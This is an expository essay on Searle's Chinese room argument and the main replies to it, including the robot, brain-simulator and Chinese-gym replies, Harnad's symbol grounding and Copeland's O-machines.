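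Van Emden and Vellino know of a lookup room that exists, and it plays chess. When only the two kings and one pawn are left, there are few enough positions to list them all with the best move for each. A list published in 1977 had 98,304 entries. Printed at 100 to the page, it would fill a book of under 1,000 pages, and a man who used it would play this ending perfectly. Van Emden and Vellino agree with Searle that using it would involve no thought. One of Turing's sample questions is of this type, with a king and rook against a lone king. There are at most 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 ways to place three pieces on a board, so a long but feasible table could answer it.

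A small program can play the same endings without a table by searching through the continuations the rules allow. Its moves would be just as good, and an opponent couldn't tell which method had produced them. Chess therefore shares one of the problems people see in the Turing test. A checkmate doesn't depend on a judge who could be fooled, but it reveals no more than a fluent answer does about how the player arrived at it.

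Other programs fall between pure tables and pure search. They divide an ending into smaller goals, much as a chess teacher might, and search for a way to reach each one. Van Emden and Vellino studied the ending of king and queen against king and rook, where a full table has about four million entries. They argue that these mixed programs would be the most efficient to run, because a pure table needs too much memory and a pure search needs too much processing. They also repeat the computer scientist Donald Michie's complaint that a human reader can't learn from a table why a move is good. If they are right, a player with limited time and memory has a practical reason to use something like concepts, and good players are likely to do so. However, Searle could give the man in the room the mixed program too.

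### Sums in Chinese

Choi argues that the Chinese room must handle arithmetic too, because a Chinese speaker can answer arithmetic questions in Chinese and the rulebook has to pass the Turing test. The questioner can ask about any numbers, so there are infinitely many possible questions. A table would need an entry for each one, but a physical book has a finite number of pages. The part of the book that deals with arithmetic must therefore contain a general method, and Choi thinks the same holds for geography, history and every other open-ended subject.

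The proof is valid for a room that must answer every arithmetic question correctly. The Turing test doesn't require that, and even Turing's imaginary witness got a sum wrong. A person asked to multiply two thousand-digit numbers would refuse, and a rulebook could include the same refusal. Every conversation also ends, so only a finite number of questions could come up in one. On this point the argument is better off without the Turing test. Levesque's version avoids these difficulties because it sets a fixed addition task, on one sheet of paper, and accepts only the right total.

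Choi offers a definition of knowing. A system memorizes a subject if its description has to grow as it gives more answers, and knows the subject if a description of fixed length can produce unlimited answers. Choi measures this by dividing the logarithm of the number of independent outputs by the length of the system's description. A single-digit multiplication table scores about 0.01 and larger tables score lower, while a general method's score keeps rising as the numbers it multiplies get longer.

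The definition has some odd results. A circuit that correctly adds numbers of a certain length doesn't count as knowing addition, because a circuit for longer numbers needs more parts. Levesque's pamphlet, changed slightly to handle lists of any length, does count. Choi accepts this and says that the knowing is in the rulebook. The definition is a useful measure of how far a method generalizes, and it makes the difference between Levesque's two books precise. Choi also claims to have refuted Searle's premise that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, for subjects where correctness can be specified. But Searle had granted from the beginning that the outputs were correct. If "knowing" means producing correct outputs by a general method, he can agree that the book knows arithmetic, just as he could agree that Schank's program "understood" stories in Schank's technical sense. He can still say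 that neither has the understanding he was asking about.

### Whether he has learned to add

Levesque's claim about the man is closer to Searle's question, since it says that a person who memorizes the pamphlet comes to know how to add. The claim is quite plausible, because children learn column addition in much the same way, and we still say they know how to add even though they began by memorizing a table.

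But Levesque's person can read numerals, whereas the symbols in Searle's room mean nothing to the man inside. A matching version of the Summation Room would replace the ten digits with ten unfamiliar shapes. Levesque mentions this version in a footnote and thinks it makes no difference, because the man would still know how to add, even if he didn't realize he was adding and had never heard of addition or numbers. Levesque compares him to Bob, who speaks French without knowing that it is Alice's first language. Bob knows how to speak Alice's first language, although he doesn't know that he does.

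The two cases are quite different. Bob lacks only a fact about Alice, and he can order lunch in French, follow a film and tell a joke. The man with the disguised numerals can't use his sums for anything. If he had three apples in one hand and four in the other, he couldn't use the pamphlet to work out how many he had. He couldn't check a bill, and he wouldn't know which of two totals was larger or when a problem called for adding. A reply to Levesque can grant that the man has mastered a procedure that is in fact addition while denying that he understands anything about numbers.

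He might work out some of this from his table. One of the ten shapes never changes the digit it is combined with, and another, combined with each result in turn, produces all the shapes in a fixed order. A thoughtful man might notice this and suspect that these two shapes were zero and one. Kaernbach's participants, who had learned the rules of a small number system in the form of letters, reported no such discovery. As with the chess player who starts to see patterns, the man would have made the discovery himself.

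Levesque's case depends on treating two kinds of book as one. The imaginary manual teaches the man Chinese by connecting Chinese words to English ones he already understands. The pamphlet, with its numerals disguised, doesn't connect its symbols to anything. It does teach a general method, which the giant table could not do, and Levesque has shown that only a book with such a method can exist. He also seems right that a book for Chinese would need a real method even more. But it doesn't follow that the method would tell the man what the characters mean, and Searle always claimed that no method, however general, would do that.

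If the adder already knows how to count, he needs only a list of the ten shapes and their values to turn his routine into ordinary arithmetic. A chess player in the chess room would need only a key to the notation. The student who had spent 700 days on one Portuguese sentence could be told exactly what he had been doing and would still have all of Portuguese to learn. The man in Searle's room would need something like a complete Chinese dictionary as a key to his symbols.

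The main drawback of replacing conversation with chess or arithmetic is that the rules largely determine what a knight or a zero is. A critic can therefore say that the man who has mastered them lacks only a label, and that his ignorance is less significant than it looks. He would lack much more with a language. A chess player can learn what a knight does from the game alone, but a man could follow every rule for the Chinese word for "hamburger" without ever connecting it with food.

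## Rooms connected to the world

The man in the room can't connect the Chinese word for "hamburger" with food, because nothing reaches him except writing. Most people who know what a hamburger is have seen or eaten one, or have heard it described in terms of other things they have seen and eaten. Turing's game leaves out this kind of experience, since the interrogator can't hand the witness a hamburger and ask what it is. Perhaps Searle's room shows only that a computer can't learn what words mean while it is cut off from the things they stand for.

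### A camera on the robot

Searle heard this objection at Yale and called it the robot reply. Suppose a computer inside a robot controlled everything the robot did. The robot would have a television camera for eyes and motors to move its arms and legs, and it would walk about, hammer nails, eat and drink. Supporters of the reply said that the robot would genuinely understand, unlike Schank's computer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett, Margaret Boden, Georges Rey and Stevan Harnad have all endorsed some version of the reply at some point.

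Searle first answered that anyone who makes the robot reply gives up strong AI. They add causal relations with the outside world to the program, so they tacitly concede that thinking involves more than manipulating formal symbols. He was right about this, because if a computer needs a camera before it can understand, then running the program is not enough.

But Searle also thought that the camera and motors would add no understanding. He imagined the man in place of the robot's computer, with more Chinese symbols and more English rules for matching them. Some of the symbols now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this, or even that there is a robot. In the encyclopedia's version, the camera's output reaches him as binary digits on a ticker tape. Searle concluded that the man understands no more than before, and that the robot has no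 mental states and moves only because of its wiring and program. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) describes what the sensors supply, on this view, as "just more Chinese".

Camera data differ slightly from Chinese, though. Suppose the man noticed that the digits came in blocks of a million. If he copied a block onto squared paper, a thousand digits to a row, and shaded the squares marked 1, he might see a rough picture of a hamburger. He couldn't do this with the Chinese word, because its shape has nothing to do with the shape of the food.

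This helps the robot reply less than it might seem to. The rulebook had no instruction to draw anything, and the man would recognize the picture only because he had seen hamburgers before he entered the room. In 1991 the philosopher Tim Crane made a similar suggestion, that if the man had memorized the rules and begun to act in the world of Chinese people, he would soon realize what the symbols meant. He probably would, but because of what he saw and heard, not because of the program.

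The robot's conversation gives its defenders a better argument. In the encyclopedia's example, someone asks the robot in Chinese what it sees, and it answers that it sees its old friend Shakey. When someone phones Searle in the room and asks him the same question in English, he complains about the same four walls and the endless instruction books. If the robot went on a rampage and smashed much of Tokyo, nobody would charge Searle with murder. So if anyone is seeing and acting, it isn't Searle. This is the virtual mind reply again, now using actions as well as words to distinguish the two minds, and it still doesn't show that the second mind exists.

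### Why Searle can't become the robot

Harnad thought the robot reply contained the seeds of a good answer, but that its supporters had used it only to prop up the systems reply. He wanted to change the test. His Total Turing test extends Turing's from written conversation to everything that a person can do with a body in the world, and a candidate has to do it all so well that people can't tell it from one of themselves. His argument about this test, which he gives in his 2001 paper and in his 2005 encyclopedia entry, can be set out in four steps:

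1. Searle can run any program himself and report whether he understands, because computationalists say that the hardware is irrelevant.
2. Sensors and motors are not programs. A camera has to turn real light into signals, and a simulated camera doesn't do that, just as a simulated plane doesn't fly.
3. A robot that passes the Total Turing test is therefore more than a running program. Searle can take over its computing, but he can't become the whole robot.
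4. His report that he understands nothing therefore doesn't settle whether the robot understands.

The third step resembles the systems reply, since in both the man is only a part of something larger. Searle could answer the systems reply by having the man memorize the rules, but that answer doesn't work against the third step because the man can't memorize a camera.

If Harnad is right, Searle's argument works against a computer that passes the written test but fails against a robot that passes the Total Turing test. This difference has more to do with the candidates than with the tests, since Harnad says the argument would also fail against a system that passed only the written test if that system relied partly on something other than computation. A program alone might pass the written test, but no program can pick up a cup by itself, so anything that passes the Total Turing test must contain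 parts that the man can't take over by following rules.

Harnad doesn't offer this as a way to save computationalism. If a mind needs sensors or other noncomputational parts, then mental states are not just computational states. He thinks Searle showed this but then claimed too much, because thinking could still be partly computation.

In *The Failures of Computationalism*, Searle (1993) wrote that he and Harnad agreed about the "knockout blow to Strong AI" but about little else. Searle argued that an artificial brain would have to duplicate the causal powers of real brains, as an aeroplane duplicates a bird's power to overcome gravity, and that syntax would never be enough for that. He could not see that Harnad's robot addressed these problems at all, and he thought the argument looked like a variant of the robot reply he had answered in 1980.

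Harnad's robot differs from the Yale version in one important way: it need not do all its thinking by computing. In the Yale robot, a computer does all the thinking and the camera only supplies input. Searle could fairly say that the man would still be doing all the computing, and Harnad agrees. But in Harnad's robot, the sensors and other non-computational parts may belong to whatever does the understanding, and the man doesn't replace those. Searle can say that no such parts would be enough without the causal powers of a brain. He may be right, but the man's failure to understand Chinese is not evidence for that claim.

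### A dictionary with no way out

Searle can't examine the robot from the inside, but that is no reason to think it understands. Harnad's positive reason for wanting sensors is what he called the symbol grounding problem, which he explained using the example of a dictionary.

If you knew no Chinese, you couldn't learn it from a dictionary that defines every Chinese word in Chinese, because each definition would only lead you to more characters you didn't understand. Someone who already knew some Chinese could use the dictionary to learn more. In *Alan Turing and the "Easy" and "Hard" Problem of Cognition*, Harnad (2012) gives the example of defining "zebra" as "horse" plus "stripes", which works for a person who knows what horses and stripes are. "Stripes" might in turn be defined as "horizontal" plus "lines", but this can't continue indefinitely. Some words must get their meaning from a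 person's ability to recognize, sort, handle and name the things they stand for.

Only some words need to be connected directly to the world. Once you can pick out horses and stripes, you can learn "zebra" from its definition without ever having seen a zebra. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a mathematical network of words linked by their definitions, and examines how many words a reader must already know to learn all the others from the dictionary.

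Harnad's dictionary and Searle's Chinese room are easy to confuse. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad's problem concerned only programs that work with explicit symbols, while Searle also criticized connectionist programs, which imitate networks of nerve cells. Harnad hoped to solve his problem by connecting symbols to the world through artificial neural networks that learn to sort what the sensors detect, but Searle never thought that a different kind of program would help.

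A robot's sensors could plausibly connect its symbols to things in the world, not just to other symbols. If its symbol for "zebra" reliably becomes active when a zebra walks past, and leads the robot to point at the zebra when asked, the symbol has a connection with zebras that no definition could give it. But the man inside the robot sees only a string of digits followed by a rule, so the sensors help him no more than a longer dictionary would.

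### Fodor and the man in the robot's head

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, one of the main developers of the computational theory that Searle was attacking, thought that the man's position was irrelevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his 1980 reply, Fodor accepted that running the same program as a brain is not enough to have the brain's beliefs. But he said that a computer with the right causal connections to the world might have beliefs about it, and that connections running through a man in the robot's head were not the right ones. He objected that Searle had found one arrangement that didn't work and had inferred that none would.

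This is fair as a point about logic, but it is harder to see why the man should spoil the connection. If he follows the rulebook without mistakes, zebras still produce the "zebra" symbol, and the symbol still makes the robot point. Coded map references can still refer to a bridge even if the soldier who passes them on doesn't know what they are. Fodor also admitted that nobody knew what the right connections were, so he couldn't explain what was wrong with these.

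Someone who favors Fodor's approach would do better to say that the robot's symbols are about zebras even while the man is handling them. Many philosophers were coming to think of meaning this way when Searle published his argument. In 1981 Hilary Putnam imagined a brain kept in a vat since birth and fed a simulated world by a computer. He argued that it might produce sentences that sounded like English, but its word "vat" would not refer to vats, because it had never dealt with one. If meaning depends on such outside connections, the man can't tell whether his symbols have meaning by asking himself what they mean.

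Searle resisted this view and continued to think of meaning as subjective and connected with consciousness. The disagreement is partly about what the robot was supposed to show. Outside connections can explain how a symbol might be about zebras, but the soldier's map references show that a symbol can be about something without its handler understanding it. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* suggests treating Searle's argument as a challenge to explain how a system can understand Chinese when the symbol manipulator at its centre does not. Fodor's causal connections are at most part of such an explanation.

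By 1991 Fodor had changed his reply. He now held that a machine runs a program only if each symbol causes its effect directly, with no man in between, so Searle in the room was not running the program. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of all the criticisms of his argument, and said that Fodor offered no argument for it. Fodor's new reply is close to Patrick Hayes's objection and excludes Turing's human computers in the same way.

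### Seeing through a tube

If the man is to report on the robot, someone has to describe how he could take over its sensors as well as its computing. Selmer Bringsjord and Ron Noel tried to do this in *Real Robots and the Missing Thought-Experiment in the Chinese Room Dialectic* (2002).

Harnad thought Searle faced a dilemma. If the man does only the computing, he isn't doing everything the robot does, so it isn't surprising that he can't see what the robot sees. If he does the camera's job by looking at the scene himself, then he does see it.

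The second half of the dilemma is open to doubt. Suppose the man looks out through a narrow tube that shows him one tiny spot of the scene at a time. He rates the spot's brightness from 0 to 9, writes down the digit, and moves the tube to the next spot. After a million spots, he uses the rules to work out from the digits how far to turn the cranks that move the robot's limbs, and he turns them. He is now doing the camera's work with his eyes and the motors' work with his muscles, but he never sees a hamburger and doesn't know that he has just picked one up.

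Speed matters more here than it did with letters. At one spot a second, the man would need more than eleven days to take in a single glance. People can wait for a letter, but a falling cup would land long before he finished looking at it, so he couldn't pass the Total Turing test at this pace. A faster man could pass it, but he wouldn't understand any more than the slower one.

Harnad has a better answer. Computationalists claim that any hardware will do for a program, but nobody claims that any sensors will do for Harnad's robot. A man with a tube is a different device from a camera, so his failure to understand may be no evidence about whether a robot with a camera understands.

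The tube does pose a problem for anyone who thinks the details of the sensors don't matter as long as light goes in and the right digits come out. On that view, the man with his tube and cranks has everything the robot needs to understand, so its supporters must say that something other than the man understands, as supporters of the systems reply did. A robot escapes Searle's argument completely only if it matters what the robot is made of, and Searle had always said that it did.

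### Whether the robot feels anything

In his 2012 essay, Harnad says that the conscious understanding Searle lacks in the room is a feeling. He then says that a model that passed the test, even one with sensors and motors, "may or may not feel". Explaining how we do what we do is usually called the "easy" problem, though nobody is close to solving it. The "hard" problem is explaining how and why we feel anything.

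According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harnad thinks the Chinese room shows that a grounded robot still lacks feeling. He made a weaker claim, that grounding doesn't guarantee feeling, and left open whether the robot has it.

Read that way, the essay agrees with his earlier claims. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), he wrote that no Turing test can guarantee that a body has a mind. In 2005 he wrote that only the robot could know for sure whether it understood, and *The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012) repeats the point. He had claimed that Searle couldn't use the man's ignorance to show that the robot lacked understanding, but he hadn't claimed that the robot had it.

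Harnad's two main ideas are still somewhat in tension. In his dictionary example, symbols seem to lack meaning because they aren't connected to things, and a robot can supply the connection. But Harnad also thinks that what the man in the room lacks is a feeling, which the robot may lack too. *Doing, Feeling, Meaning And Explaining* (Harnad, 2011) deals with this by calling meaning a hybrid of know-how and what it feels like to have that know-how. *Language Writ Large* (2024) likewise gives both meaning and understanding an "easy" side and a "hard" side. Grounding would then supply the know-how, such as the ability to pick out zebras. A grounded robot could have all this know-how and still lack the feeling, as the man does, though in the robot's case nobody else could find out.

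Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, objected that Harnad had no right to prefer the harder Total Turing test. Harnad had said that private experience was the only evidence of consciousness, so that no behavioural test could make it even probable that something thinks. If so, testing a robot's physical abilities as well as its writing adds no evidence. Harnad can reply that a model that does everything people do explains more of what people do than one that only writes letters. That is a good reason for a scientist to prefer the Total Turing test, but not a reason to think that a robot that passes it is more likely to understand than a computer that passes in writing.

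### The octopus on the cable

Searle and Harnad both ask what to make of a system that succeeds, whereas Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, describe one they expect to fail. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages along an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that person's place.

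The octopus does well at small talk. When the remaining islander tells her friend about a catapult she has made for throwing coconuts, the octopus may get away with replying that it is a great idea. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, which are all she has. The octopus has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks, and Bender and Koller expected it to have nothing useful to offer. They took meaning to be the relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn this relation.

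Bender and Koller pointed out that Searle starts from the opposite assumption, that a system can handle the forms of language well enough to pass for one that understands. Nothing the man in the room writes could therefore count against Searle's argument. The octopus argument depends much more on the conversation, because the octopus has to fail in it to reveal what it never learned, and this failure is a prediction that someone can check.

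Bender and Koller tried the islander's plea for help on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its replies were useless. Later models have done far better, so it was wrong to expect that models trained on text would fail at this sort of question. They give sensible advice on how to fend off a bear with sticks and suggest improvements to a coconut catapult.

This is an imperfect test of the prediction. The octopus had overheard only two people, who had presumably never discussed bears, whereas language models have learned from an enormous amount of writing, including plenty about bears, sticks and catapults. A fair test would need a situation unlike anything in that writing, and such a situation is hard to find.

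Many recent models have also learned from more than text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "language model" to cover systems that process images as well as words. It also describes programs that let a model act, observe the result and act again. Such systems are no longer in the octopus's position, so their success can't show how well they would have done with form alone. They are much closer to Searle's modified room. The man with the book of weights could work through an image as he works through a sentence, without knowing that it showed a bear.

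Bender and Koller could reply that good advice about the bear doesn't prove that a model has learned what "bear" means, since the islander supplies the meaning when she reads it. But then the octopus wouldn't have learned the meaning even if its advice saved her life, and its expected failure to give good advice would no longer be evidence about whether it had. They would need an argument that, like Searle's, applies even to a system whose answers are all good.

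## Rooms that copy a brain

A functionalist can accept everything Searle says about rulebooks, chess programs and robots and still reply that he never tried the right program. On this view, the right program is the one a Chinese speaker's brain runs, and good conversation is only a sign that a program is the right one.

Searle heard a version of this idea at Berkeley and MIT and called it the brain simulator reply. Suppose a program copies the actual sequence of nerve-cell firings in a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads a story and answers questions about it. The program copies the firings at every synapse, the junction where one nerve cell acts on another, and it may run many processes at once, as brains presumably do. Supporters of the reply argued that if we denied that this machine understood the story, we would also have to deny that the Chinese speaker did.

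No judge helps choose this program. A copy of the brain of someone who never answers strangers would serve as well as a copy of a talkative person's, though it would do very badly at Turing's game. And no one could object, as people do to lookup tables, that the program gets the right answers in the wrong way.

Searle thought this an odd reply for a supporter of strong AI to make. Its attraction was that the mind is to the brain as a program is to hardware, so researchers could study the mind without studying the brain. This is a fair criticism of Schank's kind of research, but other functionalists can answer it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andy Clark agreed with Searle in 1991 that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants. But Clark defended "microfunctionalism", which looks for the important causal roles at a much finer level, such as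 in a neural network. If he is right, researchers may have to examine brains to find the program, but something other than a brain could still run it.

### Pipes and valves

Searle answered with a version in which the man operates an elaborate set of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols arrive, the man looks up which valves to turn on and off in a program written in English. Once he has turned all the right ones, the answers come out at the far end of the pipes. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and he thought it absurd to suggest that the two together might.

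In the original room, the man did everything the computer would have done, so his ignorance of Chinese was at least relevant. Here the pipes correspond to the brain, and the man only turns the valves. Asking him whether he understands Chinese is a bit like asking a surgeon who is stimulating a patient's nerve whether she herself feels the pain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the verdict now rests on an intuition that waterworks don't understand anything.

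The encyclopedia traces this intuition to the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz, who died in 1716. In his *Monadology*, Leibniz imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing against one another, and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance, not to a machine or anything else with parts.

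Searle can't follow Leibniz that far. A visitor to an enlarged brain would see, at most, chemicals passing between cells, and nothing that looked like an understanding of Chinese either. Since Searle thinks brains cause minds, he can't treat the lack of visible understanding as proof that there is none. He needs a reason to trust the intuition about pipes but reject the same intuition about nerve cells.

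Searle could also appeal again to the man's own report that he doesn't understand Chinese. Searle said that the man could, in principle, internalize the structure of the pipes and do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination. A common estimate for a human brain is 10¹⁴ connections, so imagining each one working once, at one a second, would take him more than three million years. He would then have carried out the whole process himself and still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this repeats the case of the memorized rulebook, and a supporter of the systems reply can again say that the understanding isn't his.

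Imaginary water also doesn't push anything. Someone who thinks understanding depends on how a system's parts physically act on one another can say that the real pipes might have it and the imagined ones might not. A defender of strong AI can't give this answer, because strong AI is the claim that running the program is enough for understanding, however the man runs it.

### What the pipes leave out

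Searle treats pipes and brains differently because, he argues, the program copies the pattern in which the brain's cells fire but not the causal properties that let the brain produce mental states. He called this pattern a "formal shadow" of what the brain does.

Searle used thirst as an example in 1990. At least some kinds of thirst come from nerve cells firing in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, in response to the substance angiotensin II. A computer could simulate all this down to the last synapse. It could also simulate a stomach digesting pizza or an engine burning petrol, but the simulation couldn't digest a real pizza or power a real car. Searle thought it obvious that a simulated brain wouldn't produce a mind either. He allowed that something other than a brain might produce one if it had equivalent causal powers.

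Like Harnad's comparison with fire, this assumes that a simulation can't reproduce understanding. A simulated stomach can't digest a real pizza, but a machine that simulates a person doing a sum does get the actual total.

In *Could a Machine Think?*, published in the same issue of *Scientific American*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) asked which causal powers Searle meant. They pointed out that a brain can also smell bad when it rots and harbour slow viruses, and compared requiring an artificial mind to do the same to requiring an aircraft to lay eggs. Searle presumably meant only the powers that matter to having a mind, but they thought nobody yet knew which those were. As evidence that biochemistry might be dispensable, they described an artificial retina and cochlea that Carver Mead and his colleagues had built as electronic circuits, based on the anatomy of cats and barn owls. The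 circuits responded to real light and sound much as the organs do. They admitted that the retina couldn't be said to see anything, so this evidence is modest.

### A gym and a nation

By 1990 many researchers had turned from programs like Schank's to connectionist networks. In a simple network, a unit switches on when the weights of its connections from active units add up to at least a set threshold. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 give a total of 6, but changing the 2 to −2 reduces the total to 2. Training sets the weights, as it does in a language model. Churchland and Churchland argued that because these networks don't work by applying rules to symbols, the Chinese room argument would not apply to them even if it were sound.

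Searle replied with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of men who speak only English and do the work of the units and connections. Suppose the men pass each other green tokens to encourage a neighbour to switch on and red tokens to discourage him. Each man has a list of who gets his tokens and how many, and a trainer shouts corrections to the lists. With the right corrections, the gym would answer questions in Chinese, but nobody in it would know any Chinese, and Searle said the system as a whole would have no way to learn what any Chinese word meant.

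Churchland and Churchland found the gym less persuasive than the room. No nerve cell in an English speaker's brain understands English, but her whole brain does, so the ignorance of the men in the gym doesn't show that the gym as a whole lacks understanding. They also thought Searle's gym was far too small. A human brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells with more than 1,000 connections each, so with a person for every cell and a child running along every connection, the gym would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the populations of 10,000 Earths. If someone assembled them all and copied the brain's pathways faithfully, the Churchlands thought it would be natural to assume that this huge, slow brain could think.

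Searle's second argument needed only one man. A single machine can do, one step at a time, any computation that a network does in parallel, so the man in the room could do the whole computation by himself. Searle concluded that if doing the computation doesn't make the man understand Chinese, it doesn't make the network understand it either. The man who works through a language model's weights is an example, since the model is a network and he does all its arithmetic.

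Both versions therefore have a drawback for Searle. One man can report on the whole process, but he does in sequence what a brain does all at once. The gym is arranged more like a brain, but no one in it can report on more than a few tokens.

Ned Block had imagined something like the gym in 1978, with the population of China doing the work of a brain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, each citizen has a list of phone numbers. Certain citizens start by calling everyone on their lists, and anyone whose phone rings then calls the people on their own list. Nobody needs to speak, because only the pattern of calls matters. If the calls reproduce the pattern of activity in the brain of someone in pain, a functionalist seems committed to saying that China is in pain, even if every citizen feels fine. In 1974, Lawrence Davis had presented a similar case, in which office workers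 connected by telephone lines control a giant robot.

Block was mainly concerned with experience, which Searle's argument may also be about. He relied on how implausible it is that the nation as a whole could be in pain, and didn't infer that it feels nothing from the fact that each citizen feels nothing. His case also doesn't need the Turing test, because a person can be in pain without speaking, whereas Searle still has the gym answer questions in Chinese.

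In 1984 David Cole tried to weaken this kind of intuition by imagining that each of his own nerve cells was conscious. The cells notice the chemicals that reach them, feel themselves fire, and squirt chemicals at their neighbours. Cole thought they would find it very implausible that this squirting produced a person who understood English. They would be wrong, since their activity produces Cole, who understands English. This suggests that someone who belongs to a system, or who watches its parts at work, is in a poor position to judge what the whole can do, though it doesn't show that China could be in pain.

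### A magnet in a dark room

Churchland and Churchland agreed with Searle that the original room doesn't understand Chinese. They objected to his principle that syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics, which they thought assumed what he had to prove. To show this, they gave a parallel argument against the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who had proposed in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

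1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are neither the same thing as luminance nor sufficient for it.
4. Therefore electricity and magnetism are neither the same thing as light nor sufficient for it.

A critic in the 1860s might have supported line 3 with the experiment that Pinker borrowed for his point about speed. A man moves a magnet up and down in a dark room. Maxwell's theory implies that the room should light up, but it stays pitch dark.

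Maxwell could reply that the man moves the magnet about 10¹⁵ times too slowly. At one movement a second, the waves would be 300,000 kilometres long, while those of visible light are less than a thousandth of a millimetre. The critic answers that speed is irrelevant, since the moving magnet already has everything that Maxwell says light requires. Maxwell could then insist that the room is full of light too faint to see. His audience would laugh at him, but he would be right, and line 3 would be false. He could only ask people to wait for research into whether electromagnetic waves behave as light does.

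According to Searle, the comparison fails on either of two readings of "syntax". Electromagnetic waves have physical effects, and physicists could investigate whether these include light. But if syntax means only the formal pattern of symbols, it has no physical effects to investigate, except for bringing about the next step when the program runs. If it means the machinery running the program, that machinery might conceivably give off consciousness, as Searle's own computer gave off heat and a humming noise. Searle thought this scientifically out of the question, but his argument didn't rule it out. Even if it happened, it wouldn't support strong AI, which treats the machinery as irrelevant.

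Searle's waterworks example is a good answer to anyone who identifies the mind with an abstract program, but it leaves out the possibility that understanding depends on how the parts of a system affect one another. One pipe filling another is a physical event, just as one nerve cell making another fire is, and the two systems could share the same pattern of causes even though they are made of different materials. Most functionalists had something like this in mind. Searle can reply that they don't know why the pattern should produce understanding, which is true, but nobody yet knows why brains produce it either.

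The comparison with light works better against the pipes and the gym than against the original room, where the man reports on his own understanding. Searle judges the pipes from outside, like someone looking for light in the dark room, and he may not know how to detect the system's effects.

### From the copy to the original

Copeland (1993), in *The curious case of the Chinese gym*, argued that both of Searle's attacks on connectionism were fallacious. As Copeland sets it out, the argument from the gym has two steps:

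1. No player in the gym understands Chinese.
2. Therefore the gym as a whole does not understand Chinese.
3. Therefore the network that the gym simulates does not understand Chinese.

The step to line 2 goes from the parts to the whole, the kind of inference criticized in the systems reply. Copeland compares it to inferring that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because its cleaner never has. But many people will believe line 2 anyway, because a crowd passing tokens doesn't seem capable of understanding anything, so Copeland asks what would follow if they were right.

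The step to line 3 has the form "S simulates N, S lacks understanding, so N lacks it". Searle had often warned against confusing a simulation with the real thing, since a simulated storm doesn't make anybody wet. It would be just as bad to infer that real storms don't make people wet because simulated ones don't. This is the same inference in reverse, so if either is invalid, both are. Searle therefore can't use the storm example against his opponents and also draw conclusions about a network from a simulation of it.

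Copeland makes an exception for computation, because a sufficiently exact simulation of a computational process is that process. If the gym simulated the network exactly enough, its lack of understanding would show that the network lacked understanding too. But Copeland doesn't think people with tokens could exactly simulate a network of perhaps 10¹⁵ connections. He says that if Searle stipulates that they can, Searle is asking about a world so unlike ours that we should expect strange things in it, and our intuitions about crowds no longer help.

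The charge of invalidity is fair if Searle's conclusion is that the network doesn't understand Chinese. But in 1990 he concluded only that it doesn't understand solely by virtue of its computations. He agreed that a big enough gym might have mental features that its members lack, but said that these would have nothing to do with computation. If the gym and the network do the same computation and only the network understands, then something besides the computation must explain the difference. So his conclusion about computation follows if the gym does the same computation and lacks understanding. Searle hasn't established that the gym lacks understanding, because the step to line 2 remains unsupported.

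### Programs that nobody could run by hand

Searle also assumed that a man could carry out the brain's program, whatever it was. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he denied that the mind is a program, but treated it as a separate question whether a digital computer can simulate the brain. Elsewhere he answered yes to that question, because he thought a digital computer can simulate anything one can describe precisely enough as a series of steps. He attributed this principle to the logician Alonzo Church.

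Copeland says in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain* that this gets Church's thesis wrong. The thesis is that a Turing machine, Turing's simple mathematical model of a computer, can calculate anything a person can calculate by following exact instructions with pencil and paper. It does not include the claim that every machine, or every brain, works by steps that such a person could carry out.

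In his doctoral thesis of 1938, Turing described O-machines, which work like ordinary computers except that they have an extra basic operation, an "oracle", that gives answers no ordinary program can calculate. One such oracle would determine whether any given program, with any given input, will eventually stop. A man with pencil and paper could run the program by hand. If it stopped, he would have his answer, but if it was still running after a million steps, he might not know whether it would ever stop. Turing had proved that no ordinary program gives the right answer in every case.

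If the brain were an O-machine, the man in the room couldn't run its program by hand, however much time and paper he had. Its program could still be purely formal, and functionalism could still be true, but the room would be no evidence against it. Copeland doesn't claim that the brain is an O-machine. He thinks that only scientific research can settle the question, and that Searle was wrong to think logic had already settled it.

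This possibility is little help to someone who hopes to build a mind by programming an ordinary computer, because the computer couldn't run the program either. The mind could still be some kind of program, but strong AI would lose the practical promise that made it exciting.

In *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability* (2007), Mark Sprevak also argues that Searle misused Church's thesis and that the room can't run every program. He concludes that someone could accept Searle's argument and still hold that understanding consists in running a program. Filipovic points out in *Chinese room and program identity* (2017) that Sprevak reaches this conclusion while agreeing with Searle that nothing in the room understands.

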